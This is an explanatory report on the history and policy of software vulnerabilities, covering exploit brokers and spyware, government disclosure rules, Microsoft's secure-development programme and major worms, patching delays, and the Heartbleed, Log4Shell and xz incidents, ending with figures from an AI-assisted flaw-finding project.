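Apple adds bonuses that can take its offer above $5 million. All of these figures are advertised maximums, and a broker has a reason to advertise a large one. *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt* (Cluley, 2012) reported the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian's view that vendors would never win a bidding war with the NSA, and the figures partly support him. Vendors don't have to match every offer, because a bounty is legal and fairly quick, and the finder can often take public credit. But a vendor that pays $5,000 for a flaw worth $500,000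 elsewhere is relying on the finder's conscience.

### Spyware vendors and the Trenchant thefts

Some buyers build exploits into spyware, which they sell with training and support to police forces and intelligence services. The customer needs no skill in finding flaws. The best-known product, Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments, to fight crime and terrorism. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors, suppliers and people in this market across 42 countries.

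Governments have also used these tools against critics. Of the 48 governments that Freedom House, an American democracy group, accuses of pursuing exiles abroad, at least 19 use commercial spyware. In October 2026 Amnesty International named Morocco's domestic intelligence service as a user of Pegasus, based on evidence from a former employee, leaked data and examinations of phones. Amnesty analysed 103 Moroccan numbers, of which 22 belonged to journalists and media workers who were potential targets, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ Urges Morocco to End Press Surveillance Following Amnesty Report*. Morocco has denied using spyware against its citizens.

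Companies that sell only to friendly governments can also lose control of their exploits. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that makes exploits for the United States and its allies. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Between April 2022 and August 2025 he stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to a Russian broker. Prosecutors did not name the broker, but CyberScoop found that details read in court pointed to Operation Zero.

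Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million and he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). He received about $160,000 an item, far less than the $20 million the broker advertised, although he sold components and not complete attacks. He kept selling after the FBI interviewed him. A U.S. Department of Justice release of the same title (2026) puts the company's loss at $35 million. His lawyer argued that he had sold only the tools he thought least likely to do harm, as Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. But Williams could not control what the broker's customers did with them.

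### Whether governments should keep flaws secret

A government that finds or buys a zero-day can use it for spying or tell the vendor. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency with a newly discovered flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other agencies on a review board, including the departments of the Treasury, State, Commerce and Homeland Security, the FBI and the CIA. Each has five working days to agree with the submitting agency's recommendation or object. If discussion doesn't settle a dispute, the board votes, and the losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council.

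The members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, whether owners would install a patch, and how much the intelligence is worth. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven working days. Otherwise, they review the flaw again every year.

The charter exempts flaws that the government has promised a seller or foreign partner it would keep secret. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California, and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The Washington Post later identified the company as Azimuth Security, one of the firms that became Trenchant.

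Supporters of keeping some flaws secret argue that spies and police need a way into the devices of terrorists and hostile officials, and that rival states will keep their own flaws secret whatever America does. Disclosing a flaw can also reveal how an earlier operation worked. Opponents answer that the same flaws leave hospitals and banks at home open to attack. A collection of exploits can also leak. One stolen from the NSA helped the WannaCry worm spread in 2017. And government money draws people who are skilled at finding flaws away from vendors.

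Rediscovery rates are central to this argument. In the collection that RAND studied, a zero-day and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. The 2017 estimates of rediscovery range from 5.7 to 20 percent a year, which means an outsider has about a 33 to 79 percent chance of finding a given flaw over those 6.9 years. A low rate makes secrecy safer against independent discovery, but not against theft by someone like Williams, who had access to the stored exploits.

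Outsiders cannot check how well the board chooses. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it had reviewed, but it did not say whether it had used them first. For the 2023 fiscal year, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which it had first reviewed in earlier years. It did not report how many it kept secret, so the 39 could be most of the total or a small part of it.

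### Attempts to control the trade

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015, researchers objected that anyone sending a foreign vendor an exploit to get a flaw fixed might need a licence. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 the group exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the controls. Members still apply them unevenly. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026), written for a Stockholm research institute, tries to clarify how the controls cover hacking tools.

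The United States has also acted against particular companies. In November 2021 it restricted American exports to NSO, and within weeks the rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. NSO survived, and American investors bought control of it in 2025. In February 2026, on the day Williams was sentenced, the Treasury and State departments imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, calls the sanctions the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets. They may frighten Western sellers, but they cannot stop Russian agencies from buying.

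Britain and France began a diplomatic effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), published by the British government, asks governments to license exports for a named user and purpose, consider barring irresponsible vendors from public contracts, and define a process for deciding what to do with flaws they find. The code is voluntary, and the French Foreign Ministry counted 21 supporters at its launch in April 2025. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports 27 supporters by July 2026 and cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such tools. Israel and India, where many vendors are based, do not take part.

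On 11 November 2026, governments in the Pall Mall Process adopted guidelines for commercial hacking companies. Under the guidelines, vendors should vet their customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, notes that there are no penalties, so any pressure has to come from governments that buy the tools and license their export. Only 14 of the 43 countries at the meeting signed, including the United States, according to the Greek news site Dnews in *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that human rights groups said the guidelines fall short.

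Supporters can point to discussions within governments that had never debated their use of spyware. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former United Nations human rights expert, thinks the process instead makes spyware respectable by setting terms for its use. Nobody has shown that abuse has fallen, and it would be hard to do so because most sales are secret. The evidence that pressure can hurt a vendor comes mainly from measures with legal force, such as the export restrictions on NSO. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that a code without a way to hold states to it is a "mere declaration of intent", but she doubts that governments that rely on these tools would accept being held to a code.

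## Microsoft from Code Red to WannaCry: safer code and uninstalled patches

Bounty programs and brokers pay for flaws in software that vendors have already released. In 2002 Microsoft, whose Windows ran most of the world's personal computers, set out to release software with fewer flaws.

### The worms of 2001

On 18 June 2001 Microsoft released a patch for a buffer overflow in its web server, in a component that helped visitors search a website. The Morris worm had exploited the same kind of flaw in finger. Windows 2000 Server installed the web server by default, so many owners did not know they were running one.

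The Code Red worm began exploiting the flaw 25 days later. Its first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. It then directed them to flood the White House website with traffic, but the site's operators avoided the attack by moving the site to another address.

Nimda followed in September. It spread through email attachments, shared folders, infected web pages and back doors left by an earlier worm, so it could still enter a company with a patched web server through an employee's browser. Gartner, a research firm, advised companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look for a different web server, which gave Microsoft a commercial reason to act. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* lists both worms among the attacks that led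 to Bill Gates's memo.

### The memo and the halt in development

In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates emailed him the following Monday to say he had read the book and loved it.

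In a memo on 15 January 2002, Gates told every employee that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo in full and suspected a public relations exercise. It pointed out that Gates was praising a safety change to the Outlook mail program that Microsoft had made only after years of embarrassment.

Under the new policy, the company sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming, and work on Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt", according to ESJ's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003).

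### The Security Development Lifecycle

A month of training would not help with the next product, so in 2004 Microsoft's leaders approved a permanent procedure. Steve Lipner, who directed the company's security assurance work, described it that year in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. The table lists its main steps as they developed over the next few years, and a flaw that each could catch.

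| Step | What happens | A flaw it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Programmers learn how attackers use common mistakes | A program that accepts two dots in a file name, as Paperbarn did |
| Threat modelling | Designers list what a stranger can reach and what could go wrong there | A search component that runs on every server, although few owners need it |
| Banned functions | Programmers may not use old commands that copy data without a limit | The overflow in finger |
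| Automated analysis | A tool reads the code and reports suspicious patterns | A message length that the program trusts without checking |
| Final review | A separate team decides whether the product is ready | A debugging option left on, as in sendmail |
| Response | Engineers repair reported flaws and look for the same mistake elsewhere | A flaw that every earlier step missed |

Designers do the threat modelling before programmers write any code, because some mistakes are in the design. A scanning tool would find nothing wrong with a well-written component that should not have been running. A separate team does the final review because the people who built the product have a release date to meet. None of these steps would reliably catch a trap door like the one in Multics, which was written to look like ordinary code.

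### What the bulletin counts show

Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes with patches. It counted 40 bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server in the first 320 days after release, and 9 for Windows Server 2003 over the same period. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a later count of 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. Howard called the results encouraging but drew no firm conclusions.

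He was right to be cautious about these counts. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and Microsoft decided how to group them and how severely to rate them. Windows Server 2003 also came with many features switched off, so a flaw in one of them might get a lower rating than it would have had in Windows 2000. That made customers safer, but the flaw was still in the code. The counts also depend on how hard outsiders looked for flaws, which nobody recorded, and there was no similar product built the old way over the same period to compare them with. Nor do they cover how Microsoft runs its own services, such as the mail service that intruders entered in 2023. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) had warned within days of the memo that this kind of progress would be hard to measure.

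A fall from 40 to 9 is still large, and at least some of it probably came from better code. But most customers were still running older versions of Windows, which the new process could not make safer.

### Four worms that arrived after the patch

| Worm | Patch released | Worm appeared | Days between | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 13 July 2001 | 25 | About 359,000 |
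| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | About 75,000 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | At least 8 million, on Microsoft's estimate |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 | More than 200,000 |

Anyone who installed each patch within three weeks would have been safe from all four.

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. The worm was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network message, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for any administrator to respond. Many administrators had not installed the patch because it required copying files by hand, or because the database was hidden inside another company's product. Some of Microsoft's own machines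 were infected too.

Blaster spread among home and office computers through a flaw in a Windows service that accepts instructions from other machines. Programmers had just spent months searching the code of Windows Server 2003 for flaws and missed this one. But they had built the system with a compiler setting that usually turned this kind of attack into a crash.

### WannaCry

WannaCry used an exploit called EternalBlue, which the NSA had written for a flaw in Windows file sharing and kept for its own operations. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it knew of the loss, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

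On 12 May somebody released a worm built around it. WannaCry looked for computers that accepted file-sharing connections, sent each one messages that overflowed a space in its memory, and installed itself without anyone clicking anything. It then encrypted the owner's files, demanded $300 in bitcoin for the key, and looked for more machines to infect. Victims who paid could not count on getting the key, because the attackers had no reliable way to tell who had paid. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

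Before encrypting anything, the worm tried to contact a web address made of random-looking letters, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed the address that afternoon and registered it for about $11 to count infections. This stopped most of the attack, but the worm had already reached about 150 countries.

The National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, investigated the damage to the health service in England. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and similar services. It infected 34 of them, and the other 46 lost services without being infected, for example because they disconnected their systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Staff went back to pen and paper, and in five areas some emergency patients had to travel to more distant hospitals.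 The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was above 19,000. The health department later put the cost at £92 million.

Most of the infected health service machines ran Windows 7, although early news reports blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. A patch for Windows 7 had been available for 59 days, and the service's computing agency had told trusts in March and again in April to install it. The agency could not force them to, and the health department did not know how many had complied. Inspectors had assessed the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

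### Why organisations wait

Some hospitals could not patch every machine. A scanner may run an old version of Windows that only the manufacturer is allowed to change. A hospital that bought the scanner to last 15 years will not replace it just because its software is out of date. WannaCry infected about 1,200 pieces of diagnostic equipment or locked staff out of them.

Patches can also do damage. The day after it launched Windows Server 2003 in April 2003, Microsoft admitted a quality problem with a critical patch for an earlier system, as MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) reports. An administrator who waits a week or two lets other people discover such problems. In 2002 Steve Beattie and colleagues tried to work out how long to wait by comparing the risk of installing a patch that the vendor will later withdraw, which falls with time, with the risk of an attack, which rises. They found that the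 best times to install were about 10 and 30 days after release. Anyone who waited 30 days would have been exposed to both Code Red and Blaster.

### Monthly and automatic updates

Until late 2003 Microsoft released patches whenever they were ready, so administrators might have to arrange tests and a shutdown several times a month. That October it began releasing nearly all of them on the second Tuesday of each month, and other vendors adopted similar schedules. Administrators can now plan ahead, but a patch finished the day after a release usually waits about four weeks for the next one. Attackers also know which day they can start comparing the old and new versions of the software to find the flaws.

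Automatic updates meant that most home users no longer had to decide whether to install a patch. In 2004 an update to Windows XP prompted owners to turn on automatic updates and switched on a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections like the ones Blaster used. From 2015 home users of Windows 10 could delay updates but not easily refuse them. Most of the remaining delay is in organisations, because they can still hold updates back for testing.

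Automatic updates can also spread a mistake before anyone can stop it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Vendors can limit the damage by updating a small share of machines first and checking for problems, though the rest then stay exposed for longer to the threats the update addresses.

### How long patching takes now

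Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities more often than by using stolen passwords. This was a first in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

The study also measures delays in repairing flaws, counting only those that attackers are known to have exploited. More than 13,000 organisations fully repaired 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, CyberScoop reports. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

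Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of only 9 days from the same project. He works for Qualys, a company that scans its customers' machines for flaws and supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. The two medians measure different things. If a hospital has 100 machines with the same flaw, it might patch 90 by day 9 and the last on day 43. A typical machine then waits 9 days or less, but the hospital takes 43 days to patch them all, and an intruder may need only one unpatched machine.

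| Qualys records | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of a listed flaw on a machine | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Share still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Share patched before the flaw was listed | 16.6% | 12.1% |

The 28 days start from when CISA, the American cyber agency, listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of cases grew faster. Verizon suggests that the figures may show a limit to the speed of any process in which people must approve each step. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, will close the gap.

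The evidence for such a limit is thin. The number of cases rises when attackers use more flaws, but also when Qualys scans more machines. The data cover only scanned machines, and organisations that pay for scanning probably patch faster than those that do not. The records also end before the surge of AI-discovered flaws in 2026. Verizon found that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar techniques, but Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes the company's warning that this finding might be out of date before publication.

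### How soon attackers arrive

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures how quickly attackers exploit flaws. For flaws that attackers are known to have used, it averages the number of days from the patch to the first known attack. If the attack came before the patch, the number is negative.

| Period | Mean days from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
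| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

The first three figures come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, the 2023 figure from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*.

The average in this series can fall even if attackers get no faster at exploiting flaws after a patch, because it also falls when more flaws are attacked before one. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, four of them 30 days after the patch and six of them 10 days before it. The mean is (4 × 30 − 6 × 10)/10, or 6 days. If the next year's split is two and eight, the mean falls to −2 days. A shift like this explains part of the drop in 2023, when 97 of the 138 flaws were zero-days, according to Help Net Security. But attacks after a patch also came sooner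 that year, so the trend is partly real. The average will also fall if investigators get better at finding old break-ins. The series leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked, so it cannot be used to predict what will happen to a typical flaw.

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the number has not risen steadily.

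Patching is still useful despite the negative average, because the first attackers are rarely the only ones. Mandiant found that at least four groups had probably used a flaw in SAP's business software before the patch came out in April 2025. Six more groups began using it afterwards, and installing the patch promptly would have stopped them.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

CISA began its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021. It adds a flaw when the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and owners can do something about it, usually by installing a patch. Civilian federal agencies must then act by CISA's deadline. Under the original order, they usually had two or three weeks, according to runZero, a security company. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that they faced no penalty for being late.

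Agencies seem to have moved faster because of the list. In 2023 CISA reported that agencies repaired listed flaws an average of nine days sooner than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. Some of that difference would exist without the orders, since vendors and the press also issue urgent warnings about flaws under attack. Most of the organisations in Verizon's study did not have to meet CISA's deadlines, so the study's poor figures are not evidence that the orders failed.

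On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the old rules with CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). Agencies must now ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can the public reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

If the answers all point to the highest risk, the agency has three days to repair the flaw and must check whether an intruder has already got in. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day rule and 60 percent were less dangerous and could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA hopes agencies will use the time they save on flaws that can wait to fix the urgent ones. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the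 list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

The order gave agencies until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timetable, but CISA was already setting three-day deadlines in October. On 26 October it listed two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and set a deadline of the 29th for fixing them. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* explains that PHP is built into so many products that agencies first had to find out where they were running it. Three days before the listing, CrowdStrike had seen attempts to exploit the flaws but no successes. Some agencies may therefore have dropped other work for an attack that seldom succeeded, but waiting for proof of success would have meant waiting until someone had been attacked successfully.

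On Friday 30 October CISA listed two flaws in Ivanti's Connect Secure, which lets employees reach an office network from outside. Agencies had until Monday to fix one and until 13 November to fix the other, although intruders had combined both with a third flaw before any patch existed. Patching would not remove an intruder already inside. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that the intruders could also evade Ivanti's checking tool, so an agency could meet the Monday deadline, get a clean result and still have an intruder in its network.

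## Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor: securing software kept by volunteers

Microsoft could halt work on a product to train its programmers because it employed them. But most commercial programs contain open-source components, which anyone may read, use and change for free, and many of these depend on a few volunteers. A company that uses such a component in its product usually has no contract with the people who maintain it, and may not know who they are.

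### Heartbleed and the missing length check

OpenSSL is a library (ready-made code that other programs use) that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites. In early 2014, one person worked on it full-time, and it received about $2,000 a year in donations.

OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The faulty code did roughly this:

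```
n = length stated by the sender
send back n characters, starting where the message starts
```

If a stranger sent 5 characters and stated a length of 60,000, the server returned the 5 characters and the next 59,995 in its memory. Those might include a customer's password or the site's private key, the secret number that proves the site's identity. The patch added a check:

```
if n is greater than the real length, ignore the message
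```

Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. OpenSSL's developers released a patch on 7 April, after learning that two groups had found the flaw. Several Linux distributions got less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu and Cisco got none.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) estimated that the flaw affected between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. The range is wide because nobody had counted the sites that used the heartbeat feature before the flaw became public. The lower figure is based on an earlier survey, in which 33 percent of sites supported encryption features that OpenSSL had added along with the heartbeat, and 73 percent of those ran affected server software. The upper figure is based on data from two days after the disclosure,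 when 60 percent of sites supported the heartbeat and 91 percent of those ran affected software.

The researchers then scanned for vulnerable sites by sending an empty heartbeat message, which only unpatched servers answer. This revealed the flaw without reading the servers' memory. All but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within a day. Among the top million, 11 percent of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days and 3 percent after almost two months.

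If an attacker had already copied a site's private key, installing the patch was not enough. The site also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that ties the key to the site's name. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, 73 percent installed the patch within the next month, but only 10 percent replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14 percent kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

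The researchers also tested whether warning server operators led them to patch. Three weeks after the disclosure, they looked up email contacts for the operators of about 200,000 servers that were still vulnerable and randomly divided the contacts into two groups. They emailed one group immediately and the other nine days later. After eight days, 39.5 percent of the first group had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8 percent of the group still waiting, a relative increase of 47 percent.

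Seventeen operators answered a follow-up survey, and all had already heard of Heartbleed. Most of those who explained the delay in patching said they had missed these machines or did not control them. The experiment left out printers, cameras and similar devices, which made up more than half of the vulnerable machines, because their owners probably had no patch to install.

### Log4Shell and the component nobody could find

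Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log of events, such as failed logins. In 2013 its volunteers accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up information elsewhere while writing a log entry. If an entry contained an address in the right format, Log4j would fetch whatever was there and could run it as a program. Websites log much of what visitors type, so an attacker could take over a server by typing such an address into a login box. The flaw became known as Log4Shell.

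A patch came out on 10 December 2021, but many owners did not know whether they needed it. Suppose Marlow had added a search tool to Paperbarn, and the tool's author had used Log4j to record errors. The dental clinic's list of software would include Paperbarn, and Marlow's list of components would include the search tool, but neither list would include Log4j. Ordinary scanners often missed Log4j too, because it was packed inside other components. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, could not have warned the clinic because it does not know who uses its software.

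One American federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw, about 18 years of work for one person, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). It had to redo some of that work because researchers found more flaws in Log4j and Apache released three more fixes in December 2021. The board, a panel of officials and industry experts, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, but nobody collects reliable figures on them.

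### China's rule on reporting flaws

Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, had reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November. Apache thought an embargo was impractical for such widely used software, and its developers worked on the patch in public view. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly blacked-out picture of an exploit. The board thought the company might have worked out the flaw from a test version of the patch, but could not confirm this.

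Chen had followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, but a new Chinese rule had taken effect on 1 September. It requires vendors to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. A third party told the ministry about Log4Shell on 9 December, the day the flaw became public, according to a Reuters report cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The Chinese government told the board that Alibaba's own report came on 13 December, 19 days after Chen wrote to Apache. The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, according to Chinese press reports that ZDNet also cites.

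Alibaba probably did not break the rule. According to the South China Morning Post, the rule requires companies to report flaws in their own software but only "encourages" them to report flaws in other people's, and Log4j belonged to Apache. The rule can be read more broadly, though. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, applies the two-day duty to network operators that discover a flaw, and Alibaba Cloud is a network operator. The board asked the Chinese government about the penalty and got no answer.

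The board worried that the rule could give Chinese agencies serious flaws before anyone had patched them. In the Paperbarn case, Marlow took 57 days to write its patch, so a two-day rule would have let a government know of the flaw for 55 days while every customer was exposed. The American government can also keep flaws secret, but it has to find or buy them first. The board also worried that the penalty would deter Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign vendors. No one has found that the rule gave China a head start on Log4Shell. The ministry apparently heard of the flaw on the day it became public, and the board found no evidence of Chinese attacks before then.

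### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

Lasse Collin, an unpaid developer, had maintained xz since the 2000s. Most versions of Linux include xz, a set of tools for compressing files. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful changes. Russ Cox, a programmer, used public records to reconstruct what followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

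In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was slow to accept Tan's work. A "Dennis Ens" joined him in May. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand part of the project to someone else. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere on the internet. Cox thinks the attacker probably invented these people to pressure Collin.

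By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer". By December 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time. Tan also arranged to receive the reports from an automated service that tests open-source code for flaws, and later took control of the project's web page.

In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, a hidden entry point of the kind Karger and Schell had called a trap door. Most of it was in two compressed files that looked like test samples. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, so people who read the public source code would not have seen them. The backdoor targeted ssh, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. Ssh does not use xz itself, but several Linux distributions had modified it to load another library that does. On those systems the attacker could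 have run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that ssh logins on his test machine were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He also remembered odd warnings from a tool that checks how programs use memory, and he traced both problems to xz. He told Debian and the other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. He wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that distributions had adopted the new version mostly in test releases.

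Freund described himself as "not a security researcher". Nobody whose job was to check xz had found the backdoor in the five weeks since its release, and if the backdoor had run faster, it might have reached millions of servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

### What each remedy would have prevented

Companies and governments responded with money, better records and new legal duties. The table gives a judgement of what each of these would have done if it had been in place before the incident.

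| Remedy | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff and expert review | Probably prevented it | Might have prevented it | Made the takeover harder |
| Ingredient lists | Helped owners of devices | Shortened the search | Helped only after discovery |
| Signed builds | No effect | No effect | Helped only if built from public source |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Might have led a manufacturer to find it | Shortened some searches | Probably no effect |

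In April 2014, about two weeks after Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Google, Microsoft and other companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, and the fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), formed in 2020, took over the initiative's work. Durumeric and his colleagues thought a code review would probably have caught Heartbleed. The review board thought one would probably have caught Log4Shell too, but only if the reviewer understood the risks of the lookup feature. Apache's developers said automated testing would have missed it. Pooled funding had existed for more than seven years when Log4Shell was discovered, but nobody had used it to find the flaw. A fund has to choose among thousands of projects without knowing which one contains the next serious flaw.

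Money would have helped Collin differently, by paying for a colleague who could share the work and read Tan's changes. The complaints about slowness would then have had less force. But a fund looking for someone to help with xz in 2022 might well have hired Tan, who had the best record of contributions.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. In May 2021 President Biden ordered that suppliers to the federal government provide them, too late to make much difference to Log4Shell that December. With a complete list, including the components of components, the clinic could have searched for "Log4j" and had an answer in minutes, though the list would not have shown whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. An SBOM would not have revealed the xz backdoor, because it would have listed the poisoned version as an ordinary component.

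A signed build has a digital signature that shows who released it. Heartbleed and Log4Shell were honest mistakes in genuine releases, so signatures would have made no difference. An ordinary signature would not have stopped the xz attack either, because the attacker clearly had the signing key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out on the day of Freund's announcement. Newer tools also record which source code and which machine produced a package. A distribution that built xz from the public source would have left out the instructions that activated Tan's backdoor, and Arch Linux switched to this method when the news broke. Tan could have put the instructions in the public source too, but more people might have seen them there.

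The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main duties on manufacturers. From 11 December 2027, a company that sells software or connected devices in the EU must check the components it uses, repair flaws during a stated support period, and report any flaw it finds in one to the component's maintainer. It must also draw up an SBOM, but this need only cover the top level of components, so Marlow could list the search tool and leave out Log4j. Volunteers who earn nothing from their code are exempt, and foundations such as Apache have lighter duties and face no fines. The act therefore gives companies a reason to help maintainers, but it doesn't require them to pay anyone.

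### Project Glasswing and the wait for patches

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a project in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outside security firms reproduce some of the flaws before Anthropic reports them. Anthropic sends most of the flaws straight to maintainers, some of whom have asked for the unchecked findings.

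Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number of candidate flaws on 22 May, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) gives the number confirmed. Coopersmith (2026) copied the other May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard to a mailing list. The November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
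|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

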